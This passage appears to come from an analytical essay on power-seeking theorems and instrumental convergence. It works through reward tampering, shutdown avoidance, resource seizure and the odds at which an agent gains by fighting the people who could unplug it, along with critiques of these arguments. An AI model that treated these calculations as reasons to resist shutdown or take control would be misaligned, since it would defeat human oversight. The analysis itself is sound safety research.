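He was explaining why such a reward would be bad at getting a warehouse clean. In the same discussion, he said he thought most goals defined over observations would give an agent incentives to seek power. The two remarks are compatible, because a robot that looks only one step ahead has no reason to leave the wall, while one that plans for the next ten years has to consider that someone may repaint the wall, move the robot or unplug it.

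### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent could come to care about its reward signal even if its designers meant the signal to stand for something else. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in a 2022 article for The Decoder. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward.

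The agent's past rewards all match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which number the reward follows by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward is then the number on the paper, which refutes the idea that reward follows the box. No experiment can refute the idea that reward follows what the camera sees, because every reward arrives through the camera. In the words of the 2022 paper, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

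The argument rests on six assumptions. Each of them can fail for some kinds of agent.

| Assumption | An agent for which it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks of explanations for what happens in its environment, including its rewards, at least as well as a person does | one that learned to win at chess without thinking about reward |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | a quantilizer, or a system that imitates people |
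| It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended | one that has only ever encountered a chessboard |
| It can test the explanations cheaply | one that counts only a few steps, or that receives no further rewards |
| If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | one sealed in a room with its operator until its task ends |
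| A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one if winning is possible | one that is no more capable than the people guarding it |

The assumption about bias raises the problem of description length again. Cohen accepts that an agent trained only on chess might strongly favour the intended explanation, because "reward comes from winning" is much shorter than a description of the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that stores the result. But he expects economically useful agents to have models of the real world that already include cameras and memory cells.

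The bias needed to prevent the test depends on the horizon. Suppose the box shows 0.5, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and the test with the paper takes effort worth 0.5. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can then collect 1 at every step instead of 0.5, a gain of about 500. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives this explanation a probability above about one in 1,000. A simplicity prior that favours the box explanation by ten bits would just about prevent the test. With a million steps left, it would take 20 bits. An agent that counts only the present step wouldn't run the test even if the two explanations were equally likely, because the gain comes later.

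The assumption about winning concerns the agent's abilities rather than its goal. Cohen applies the argument only to agents capable of taking over the world, and does not claim that a system of roughly human ability would take over. There is a separate dispute about whether training produces systems that try to maximize reward.

Even if all six assumptions hold, the agent's demand for resources depends on what protection is worth to it. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that more energy could always reduce the risk of damage to the camera from threats such as asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". They conclude that the agent would compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth. "Always" is a strong claim, because extra protection may bring very little benefit.

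### What protection is worth

Suppose an agent has its reward signal at 1, the maximum, and expects to run for another 1,000 steps. Before each step, it has a 1% chance of permanently losing the signal. Its expected total reward is 0.99 + 0.99² + ... + 0.99^1000, or about 99. If it could cut the chance of loss to 0.01%, it would expect about 952.

The next table shows how the expected total depends on the chance of loss and on how far ahead the agent looks.

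| Chance of loss before each step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.47 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 632 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9.99 | 952 | 9,999 |
| 0.001% | 10.00 | 995 | 99,994 |
| 0.0001% | 10.00 | 999.5 | 632,120 |

Suppose each tenfold cut in the risk requires the agent to give up 50 points of reward. The agent with 10 steps left will make no cuts. The agent with 1,000 steps left will make two cuts, which are worth about 533 and 320 points, but not a third, which is worth only 43. The agent with a million steps left will make all four, and the last is worth more than the other three together.

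An agent that counts only its current reward gains nothing from protection, because protection affects only later steps. All four agents have the same short goal, a high reward signal, and differ only in how many steps they count.

The source of the threat also matters. If the 1% chance comes from a fault that nobody can repair, even the agent with a million steps left has no use for guards. If it comes from people who might switch the agent off, taking their resources could reduce the risk or provoke them. Suppose the agent with 1,000 steps left could try to seize control. Success would cut its risk to 0.001%, and failure would lose it the signal at once. If its risk is 1% to begin with, it does better by trying even when the chance of failure is as high as about 90%. If its risk is 0.01%, it does better by trying only when the chance of failure is below about 4%. A reward maximizer therefore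 has less reason to fight people who reliably leave it in control of its signal, but those people can no longer use the signal to direct it.

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows which threats it faces. An agent that is still learning has another reason to want control. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) interprets a term in the formula for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, as a bonus for reaching states where the agent has a lot of influence. These states offer more chances to discover useful strategies. The paper argues that an agent can therefore seek power to explore as well as to protect its reward. In the limit, Self-AIXI behaves like AIXI even with the bonus, so the extra motive matters mainly during learning.

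It is also not always clear how far ahead a reward maximizer looks. Redwood Research notes that people usually model reward-seeking AIs as responding only to local incentives, which developers control fairly tightly. But someone might promise to reinforce an action long after the agent takes it, or to run many copies of the agent in simulations with different rewards. Developers can't stop outsiders from making such offers, and if reward-seeking AIs respond to them, a short training episode would not guarantee a short horizon.

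### Testing the two expectations

Researchers could test part of this in a simulation by training agents that can set their own reward, then introducing a risk of losing control of it and offering protection at a fixed price. They could vary the number of remaining steps, the risk and the price, and compare each agent's purchases with the table. An agent that bought protection only when it was worth the price would support the view that horizon and threats determine how strongly an agent seeks resources. An agent that ignored a visible threat with many steps left would be closer to the robot staring at the wall. The test should include some risks that protection can't reduce, since an agent that bought protection against those too would be gathering resources for some other reason.

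The simulation would not show how much protection is available outside it. If each tenfold cut in risk takes ten times as much energy as the one before, an agent with a long horizon could use enormous amounts, but if a sealed vault and a spare power supply remove nearly all the risk, the same agent might stop there. Which case is closer to the truth depends on engineering and on how other people and machines respond, and the description of the goal includes neither.

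## Power-seeking theorems when no goal is favoured

In the cases discussed so far, how strongly an agent seeks resources depends on details such as its horizon and the threats it faces. Several researchers have looked for results that hold when nobody knows the agent's goal. They fix the situation, consider every goal the agent might have, and count how many give it a reason to keep its options open. Each goal counts equally, however long its description is.

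### A choice of treats

Suppose an agent can either take candy now and stop, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It cares only about which of the three it gets. The table lists every way of assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to candy, chocolate and the hug.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | take the candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | take the candy |
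| 5 | 10 | 0 | wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | wait |

These six goals form an orbit, since each reassigns the same three values. Waiting is best for four of them. If a goal ranks candy first, exchanging the values of candy and chocolate gives a goal that ranks chocolate first, and exchanging the values of candy and the hug gives one that ranks the hug first. Waiting is best for both new goals. No two candy-first goals produce the same new goal, so waiting is best for twice as many goals as taking the candy. This works for any three different values.

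Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind. Alexander Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, worked on it with four colleagues, including Rohin Shah. The proof has five steps:

1. Take a Markov decision process and remove the rewards. This leaves a finite set of states, the available actions, and the probabilities of where each action leads.
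2. Describe each policy by how often it visits each state. The descriptions of all the policies the agent could follow from a given point make up its options there.
3. Compare two sets of options. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller if exchanging some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one.
4. Take any reward function that favours the smaller set, and exchange the rewards of the same pairs of states. The new reward function favours the larger set.
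5. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

One exchange guarantees only that waiting does at least as well as taking the candy, and the second is needed to reach two thirds.

The paper also defines an agent's power in a state as the average, over many possible goals, of the reward per step it could earn from there by acting optimally, excluding the reward for its current state. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has power 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two. The measure depends on which goals go into the average, so if we were sure that an agent wanted to be off, the off state would give it the most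 power. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the two sides within every orbit.

For agents that maximize their long-run average reward, the theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. Shutdown is typically a single state with no way out, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. In Pac-Man, if a step to the left leads straight to a ghost, not stepping left is optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's score.

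The theorem does not require an open-ended goal. The agent waited only to have a choice, and once it has its favourite treat, it has nothing more to gain. The theorem also does not show that an agent is resource-hungry, because choosing between two treats instead of accepting one takes no steel or land. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

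### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers agents that see the full state of a finite world and always choose optimally. The paper says its main conclusions should extend further, but notes that the real world is usually only partly observable and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal.

The symmetry between the two sets of options must also be exact. Suppose waiting carries a 10% chance that the shop closes and the agent gets nothing, which it values at 0. If the three values are 10, 9.5 and 0, an agent that values candy at 9.5 will no longer wait, because a 90% chance of 10 is worth only 9. Taking the candy is now best for four of the six goals.

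Impatience can have the same effect. If the agent gives a treat one step later only 40% of its value, a treat worth 10 after waiting counts as only 4, less than candy worth 5, and taking the candy is again best in four of the original six cases. Turner and colleagues have a result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires the larger set to match the smaller one step for step, which an option that begins with waiting can't do.

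Finally, the theorem covers where an agent ends up but not the path it takes. Most goals do not make a robot stay forever at one particular spot in a room, but the robot may still cross that spot on its way elsewhere. The paper includes an example environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Regions the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly instead of counting goals. It divides the universe into regions. The agent allocates resources among them, and the resources determine what it can do in each. Its utility is the sum of separate values for each region's final state, the same kind of sum over places that Ngo considers simple. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's final state never affects its utility.

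Suppose the agent cares only about a factory, which will be worth 10 if built with two tonnes of steel and 15 if built with three. The agent has two tonnes and won't need them until the last step. It is indifferent to a nearby hill. If it can use one tonne to build a mine there, then recover that tonne and extract another before the last step, it will finish with a utility of 15 instead of 10. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch", because it uses resources for a while without permanently using them up. Their first lemma shows that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to never lowers its utility, provided the cheap lunch uses only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle.

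If a third tonne added nothing to the factory, the agent would have no preference between mining the hill and leaving it alone, and the model doesn't determine which it would do. An agent with a satiable goal may therefore leave the hill alone once it has enough steel. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of the work, states the general condition that the usefulness of the resources must outweigh what it takes to extract them.

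Having plenty of resources elsewhere doesn't stop an agent from mining the hill if mining it still helps, just as it doesn't stop people from taking chimpanzee habitat. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider whether trade would make such agents cooperative. In their model, an agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from taking the resources by force.

However, people on the hill have few ways to resist. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so the inhabitants might destroy equipment sent to the hill but could not sabotage the factory. The agent also knows exactly what each action will do. If resistance could spread, the agent might lose more than it gained by seizing the hill, just as Bostrom's agent could lose its million paperclips by attacking a steelworks.

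### Agents that don't choose optimally

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drop the assumption of optimal choice. They consider any procedure that makes a decision based on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting reliably switches its decision from the first set to the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that lead to the second set as to the first.

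Maximizers, some satisficers and even a procedure that picks an outcome at random are retargetable in this sense, but a procedure that always makes the same choice is not.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player explores a temple full of traps, whether most goals lead the player to survive depends on whether they score actions or outcomes. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its goal scores each move and it takes the one with the highest score, then at least four fifths of the goals in an orbit with five different scores make it choose another move and die. If its goal instead scores each final situation, the same counting argument implies that most goals make it climb down, because it can reach far more situations alive. Sceptics who offer "always take action A" as a typical short goal can therefore accept the theorem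 without expecting agents to protect themselves.

Competence matters too. The learning algorithm DQN never finds its way out of the temple's first room, whatever the reward. An algorithm that explores better can learn to leave if the reward for a sword in another room is high enough. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since a useful method can train a system for many different tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced training will produce systems that seek power for most reward functions. This conclusion is speculative, and they say it assumes that different rewards would give a system different internal goals.

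### Goals that fit the training

People don't pick a system's reward at random, so we may learn little about trained systems by counting all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals in the "training-compatible goal set". This set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

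Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training therefore fit both the goal "reach the coin" and the goal "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that a trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and can't return to any state it saw in training. Since the new states played no part in training, exchanging their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose the agent prefers to shut down, but could instead reach another state and return to it repeatedly. Exchanging the rewards of these two states makes continuing better, because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. With n such repeatable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the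 agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states give at least 90%.

The agent must be patient enough for the repeated reward to outweigh the single one. If it reaches the other state in 11 steps and stays there, the discounted number of visits is γ^10/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.835.

Two further assumptions favour the result. The first is that rewards can't be negative, which rules out an agent that loses a point for every step it stays on and so would prefer to switch off. The second is that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. Krakovna and Kramar list both as simplifications. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that their theorem replaces the assumption that agents are optimal with an assumption about training, and so still depends on an idealization.

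### A bias is not a guarantee

Gallow studies an agent with randomly selected desires and reaches a more cautious conclusion than the theorems. Besides the bias towards preserving desires, he finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later. But a bias only makes a choice more likely, and in the treats example a third of the agents still take the candy.

He also doubts that a bias towards keeping options open is a bias towards controlling people. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep an option need not want to make it as secure as possible. For example, someone may choose a job that lets them move abroad later, but not spend their savings on keeping the border open.

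The best reply is that a bias can be strong and that even a weak one may be alarming. If an agent can end up in one shutdown state or in any of 999 others, and the states differ only in their rewards, only one goal in a thousand favours shutdown. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that as the power at stake grows, a larger proportion of settings leads to power-seeking. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Both replies still need a reason to treat the goals of real systems as random draws. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) holds that critiques like Gallow's leave the safety concern in place but change what its defenders must show empirically.

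Gallow also complains that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, it is useful by definition. Tarsney accepts that his simplest results are elementary but thinks they are still informative. If one position allows an agent to improve on everything it could do in another, whatever its goal, the agent will take at least a small risk to get there.

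### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney looks for the most general true version of instrumental convergence. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. The agent is practically certain to choose it if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if the agent gained money or energy that helped with any goal.

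Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so positions rarely compare this neatly. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can solve the problem by ranking every pair of positions. In his example, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows the best expected utility available in each position when there are four outcomes.

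| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent chooses the left-hand position and the second chooses the right-hand one, even if we don't know which outcomes either of them likes. The kind of power worth having depends on the kind of goal, so predicting the choice requires knowing what kinds of goal are common. For example, an agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist may be easy to please, and so may mainly want protection against the few worlds with none. An agent that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips is hard to please and will prefer a better chance of an exceptional outcome.

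Tarsney himself gives the best reply to this negative result. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so every expected utility maximizer would like that position at least as much as any other. Almost-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an AI has a good chance of getting either, the difficulty of ranking lesser positions matters much less. But he thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively little help in predicting how AIs will behave in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for such control and seeking it is dangerous.

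He also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. Some of these would turn down even absolute power, so we could no longer be certain what any agent would choose. But if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, and the general tendency to seek power might still hold.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in discussions of instrumental convergence. The first is that some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The third and strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking needs the strongest claim, and that support for the other two doesn't establish it. For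 example, money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

His first objection to the 2021 version of Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns its conclusion. Shutdown avoidance matters most if an agent is already trying to disempower people, since it explains why they can't simply switch the agent off, but it doesn't show that the agent will try to disempower them. A defender can answer that Benson-Tilsen and Soares supply a motive for taking resources, but that motive disappears if the agent cares enough about what happens to the people on the hill.

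Thorstad's second objection uses an imaginary world called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a very large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. Dreamland contains more options than anywhere else, so by the theorem's reasoning most goals favour going there. If that is right, people could make AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

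Defenders can reply that we should count only differences that could plausibly matter to an agent. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where a reward function gives values to four kinds of item instead of to every possible screen. A Dreamland with no items would add nothing for such an agent. But counting this way also shrinks the numbers on which the strongest results depend. Leaving the first room may allow thousands of new screens but only a few new combinations of items, and in their example with a key and a sword, one exchange of values shows only that at least half of the goals favour leaving. Someone also has to decide which differences count, and counting all goals equally doesn't settle that. Favouring goals that treat similar states alike is already a step towards favouring simple goals.

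The third objection is that we can infer little about how an agent will behave from how it would behave if its values were rearranged. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. If the values he gives these two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal.

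Krakovna and Kramar offer the most direct answer, because training can't distinguish their rearranged goals from the agent's own. But they assume that new situations share no states with training, and that training doesn't influence the rewards there. A person who has learned not to rob old ladies usually doesn't need separate lessons about old men, and Thorstad expects capable systems to generalize similarly, since they learn from text about almost every area of human life.

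For example, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. Turner answers this kind of argument in his thesis much as Yudkowsky answered Henson about paperclips, by saying that an AI can know what people want and still pursue something else. The refusal shows that GPT-4o can recognize the moral objection, which Turner does not dispute, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do with a goal of its own.

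## Power-seeking theorems when simpler goals weigh more

Turner and colleagues' theorem counts every goal in an orbit once. A simplicity prior gives shorter goals more weight, and goals in the same orbit can differ greatly in length. For example, a goal that values each state by its number of paperclips is short, but randomly reassigning its values among the states usually produces a table with no pattern, which may take thousands of bits to write down. An orbit can therefore contain a few short goals and an enormous number of long ones, and the theorem doesn't establish which option the short ones favour.

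Tarsney makes the equal treatment an explicit condition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He calls a distribution over utility functions symmetric if any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. The condition expresses ignorance about the agent's final goals. Someone who thinks simpler goals are more likely rejects the condition, because they claim to know something about those goals.

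An expected utility maximizer never does worse by choosing a position that offers everything another does and more. This holds however we weight the goals, but the weights determine how many agents have a positive reason to choose that position.

### Three treats with unequal codes

In the treats example, an agent can take candy now or wait and choose between chocolate and a hug. If each possible goal values one treat and nothing else, waiting is best for two of the three goals.

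If the goals instead have codewords of different lengths, with 0 for candy, 100 for chocolate and 101 for the hug, their weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Waiting is still best for two of the three goals, but those two have only a third of the total weight. The table shows what happens when each goal in turn gets the 1-bit code.

| Goal with the 1-bit code | Weight of candy | Weight of chocolate | Weight of the hug | Share of the weight that favours waiting |
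|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| Chocolate | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 5/6 |
| Hug | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Waiting is favoured in two of the three rows. Turner made the general point in his 2021 post: whatever probabilities we assign to goals, most rearrangements of those probabilities favour power-seeking in the situations his theorems cover. The three shares average 2/3, the same as when we count the goals equally, but this average treats the three ways of assigning the codes as equally likely. Someone who knows which treat has the short code would use the share in that row instead.

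The tendency returns if we fix the code and vary the situation. Suppose candy always has the short code, but the treat on offer now is equally often candy, chocolate or a hug. The agent then waits two thirds of the time on average. This result holds as long as the immediate option is no more likely than the others to be something that short goals are about. Shutdown may not meet this condition, because the option that rules out all the others is always being off, and "be off" may well be a short goal.

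### Turner's bound

In the same post, Turner proved that a simplicity prior can't ignore power-seeking goals altogether. He used a rearrangement φ that exchanges pairs of states and turns every goal favouring the less powerful option into one favouring the more powerful option. If R is a goal of the first kind and φR is the rearranged goal, the proof has four steps:

1. To find φR's reward for a state, a program can apply φ to the state and look up R's reward for the result.
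2. A program for φR therefore needs only a program for R, a program for φ, and c bits to join them. So K(φR) is at most K(R) + K(φ) + c.
3. Each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so φR has at least 2^(−(K(φ)+c)) times the weight of R.
4. Different goals remain different after the exchange, so we can add up the weights without counting any goal twice. Together, the power-seeking goals weigh at least 2^(−(K(φ)+c)) times as much as the goals that favour the other option.

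If φ and the joining instructions take 15 bits, the power-seeking goals have at least 1/32,768 of the weight of the others. Turner thought the true figure could be much higher, because the proof ignores power-seeking goals that have short programs of their own. He also said the proof can't guarantee a higher figure, because some languages might make the other goals particularly simple.

He added that if the bound were nearly exact, a rearranged version of the prior would favour power-seeking with extremely high probability. In the example, power-seeking goals would have about one part in 32,769 of the weight under the original prior, and about 32,768 parts under the rearranged one. The rearranged prior is itself a simplicity prior, for a language that passes each program's output through φ, so two languages that differ by only 15 bits can give nearly opposite answers.

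Even a small share of power-seeking goals could matter if the goals people want an AI to have make up a smaller share, a comparison suggested by a commenter on the post. Suppose the simplest goal is 20 bits shorter than the simplest goal people would endorse. If turning a goal into a power-seeking one adds 15 bits, then some power-seeking goal is 5 bits shorter than the simplest goal people would endorse and has 32 times its weight.

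The commenter offered these numbers only as guesses. Turner thought the conclusion plausible but pointed out that the simplest goal is probably one that values every outcome equally. Rearranging the outcomes leaves this goal unchanged, and an agent with it has no reason either to seek power or to avoid it. So the argument would have to start from the simplest goal that prefers the less powerful option, which might be several bits longer.

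### How long φ is

Turner originally claimed that the number of extra bits didn't depend on the environment, because a short program could find φ by trying every rearrangement of the states until one met the theorem's conditions. But the program has to know the environment to check those conditions. Turner later corrected the post, noting that his proof had treated the environment as an input without counting the bits needed to describe it. By the same reasoning, any string would have a tiny description, since a short program that prints its input could print that string.

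When the environment is included, the bound gets weaker as the environment gets more complex. For example, an environment with 1,000 states, two actions and no regularities needs a table of 2,000 destinations of about 10 bits each, so the bound falls to about 2^(−20,000), which is useless.

Rohin Shah had made a stronger claim in a discussion of a later post by Turner: for every goal that doesn't lead to power-seeking, there are N goals that do, each longer by at most a small constant. A critic replied that specifying which of N rearrangements to use takes about log₂ N bits, so the N goals together might weigh no more than the original. Shah accepted this but still thought power-seeking would be only a little less probable.

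The critic then objected that the constant would not be small, because the program has to contain the whole environment and a test of the theorem's conditions. That would take far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment. Goals built in this way might therefore have less than 2^(−100) of the weight of the original goals, and the argument did not show that they had more. Shah retracted the claim but still thought that similar results would probably hold in practice, with a weaker effect.

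However, a search isn't always the shortest description of φ. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either switch off or settle in some other state. If it prefers being off, exchanging the rewards of those two states is enough to make it prefer staying on. Naming two states out of n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, which is about 20 bits for 1,000 states and 40 for a million. The bound still weakens as the environment grows, but much more slowly. The critic could reply that "state 1" and "state 417" assume a numbered list of states, which the language has to supply.

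In a 2023 note, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, mainly because reward functions are not the goals of trained systems. In a 2024 note, he withdrew his endorsement of the post's speculation, giving deceptive alignment as an example. The post had suggested that symmetry arguments might explain why deceptive alignment is common, and he now says that nobody knows it to be common.

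### Adding up every rearrangement

The bound uses only one rearrangement. Turner expected that including the many others would raise the bound considerably, since they were unlikely to all be complicated, but he did not compute the sum. The derivation below is not his.

Take an environment with n states and a goal R that favours the less powerful option. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 ways to reassign R's rewards among the states. A program for any of the resulting goals can have four parts:

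1. a program for R, which takes K(R) bits
2. the number n, which takes K(n) bits
3. the position of the rearrangement in a list of all n! of them, which takes log₂(n!) bits, rounded up
4. instructions for applying the rearrangement, which take c bits

Once the program has n, it can compute the length of the third part. Each rearranged goal therefore has at least 2^(−(K(n)+c))/n! times the weight of R, if c also covers the rounding. If a fraction f of the n! rearrangements produce power-seeking goals, the n! cancels, and those goals together weigh at least f × 2^(−(K(n)+c)) times as much as R.

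If R gives several states the same reward, some rearrangements produce identical goals. The program can then use a list of the distinct goals, which needs fewer bits, and the cancellation still works. Two starting goals in the same orbit lead to the same rearranged goals, so adding up the bound over every R would count some goals twice. The coding theorem solves this problem. The forum post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* explains that the total weight of all programs that output a function matches the weight of the shortest one up to a constant factor, which can go into c.

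The third part of the program works like a series of coin tosses that picks a rearrangement at random. Any simplicity prior therefore contains a small copy of the equal weighting that the theorems use, and within the copy most goals seek power whenever f is above one half. The size of the copy depends on the number of states but not on how complicated the environment is, so a complicated environment alone cannot shrink the weight of power-seeking goals to nothing. But if K(n) + c is 50 bits, the guaranteed weight is only about f × 10^(−15) times that of R.

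The factor is always less than 1, so the sum can't show that power-seeking goals have most of the weight. The derivation also works in reverse, since a fraction 1 − f of a power-seeking goal's rearrangements favour the less powerful option. With f = 0.999 and K(n) + c = 50, the weight of power-seeking goals relative to the others could be anywhere between about 2^(−50) and 2^60. Under equal weighting, the ratio would be 999 to 1, or about ten bits. Here, that advantage appears only in the 110-bit range extending ten bits further above a ratio of 1 than below it.

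The guaranteed weight also comes from goals unlike the ones people have in mind when they expect simple goals to be dangerous. If 1,000 states all have different rewards, the third part of the program takes about 8,530 bits. A typical rearranged goal is a table of rewards with no pattern, and its own weight is tiny.

Some starting goals have milder rearrangements. "Be off" rewards one state, so with 1,000 states its orbit contains only 1,000 goals. One of these is "be in state 417", which is about ten bits longer than "be off". An agent with this longer goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, but once it reaches state 417, it can use further resources only to make sure it stays there.

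Agents that plan ahead do prefer to keep their options open when their goals have no pattern. In an experiment by Beal and Smith, a chess program scored positions with arbitrary numbers, yet versions that searched further ahead consistently beat versions that searched less far. The deeper searches favoured moves that left the program with more legal moves later, because a larger set of reachable positions is more likely to contain a very high score. This confirms the counting argument for goals with no pattern, but short goals usually have a pattern.

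### Goals about the agent's own actions

As in Montezuma's Revenge, the result also depends on what a goal is allowed to mention. Turner illustrated this with an agent that sees a picture of black and white pixels and flips one pixel each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it sees. The table compares that move with flipping pixel 2 first, for a four-pixel picture over 50 steps.

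| What the goal can mention | Futures after surviving | Futures after dying | Rearranged goals that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent sees | about 3 × 10^29 | 1 | nearly all |
| The state in which it ends up | 16 | 1 | 16 in 17 |
| Everything it sees and does | about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 | half |

In the last row, a dead agent still chooses an action at every step, although its actions have no effect. It has as many possible future sequences of actions as a living agent, so the tendency to survive disappears.

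A commenter thought that this proved too much. We could add to any environment a device that only records the agent's actions. If goals can depend on the recording and all goals count equally, the tendency to survive disappears here too, although the device is a tiny part of the world. The commenter added that a realistic environment might already contain such a record. If its physics is deterministic and reversible, one could in principle work out the agent's past actions from the present position of every atom. The commenter proposed weighting goals by simplicity, since very few of the goals that depend on the record have short descriptions.

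Turner replied that the device differs from an ordinary recording because it continues to log an agent's choices after the agent is destroyed, whereas a security camera would show no further influence from the agent. The commenter answered that we could picture an agent shut in a box but still choosing. Turner also argued that goals about the log are easy to write, for example "1 if the log begins with these actions, and 0 otherwise". He expected the tendency to exist in practice because the goals people would give an agent have a lot of structure, and mentioned a simplicity prior as a rough way to represent this. But he did not find it obvious that simplicity alone would bring the tendency back.

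A rough calculation suggests that both are partly right. With two possible actions, it takes about k bits to specify a particular sequence of k actions, and there are 2^k goals that each demand one such sequence. Half of these goals require the fatal action first, so as a group they favour neither choice. They weaken the overall tendency to survive but don't reverse it. If they had half the total weight, and goals that favour surviving had 16/17 of the rest, about 72% of the total weight would favour surviving.

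The even split fails for very short rules. "Always flip pixel 1" and "always flip pixel 2" are both much shorter than most sequences of 50 actions, but the first kills the agent at once and the second keeps it alive. The language determines which of the two has the shorter code and how much total weight goals about actions get.

### Goals built from a few features

In a later post, Turner noted that nobody specifies a separate reward for each state in an environment with a trillion states. People reward things they can observe, such as the number of dots Pac-Man has eaten. Reassigning such a reward among the states usually gives a goal too complicated to specify in practice. He therefore asked what happens if we reassign values only among the features that a goal mentions.

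In his first example, an agent can go left, where there are two end states, or right, where there are three. If every state has its own reward, his theorem guarantees that at least half of the goals in each orbit favour going right. The left path offers only a triangle, while the right path offers a circle and a star, so if the reward depends only on the shape the agent stands on, at least two thirds of the goals favour going right.

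Other features weaken the tendency. If a goal can mention only whether the agent is alive or dead, being alive and being dead each count as one feature, and a tendency of 1,000 to 1 could shrink to an even split. If the features are coordinates on a map, the theorem may not apply. Suppose going left leads to negative coordinates and going right leads to positive ones. An agent rewarded for higher values of both coordinates goes right, and one penalized for them goes left. Swapping the weights that either agent's goal gives the two coordinates doesn't change its choice.

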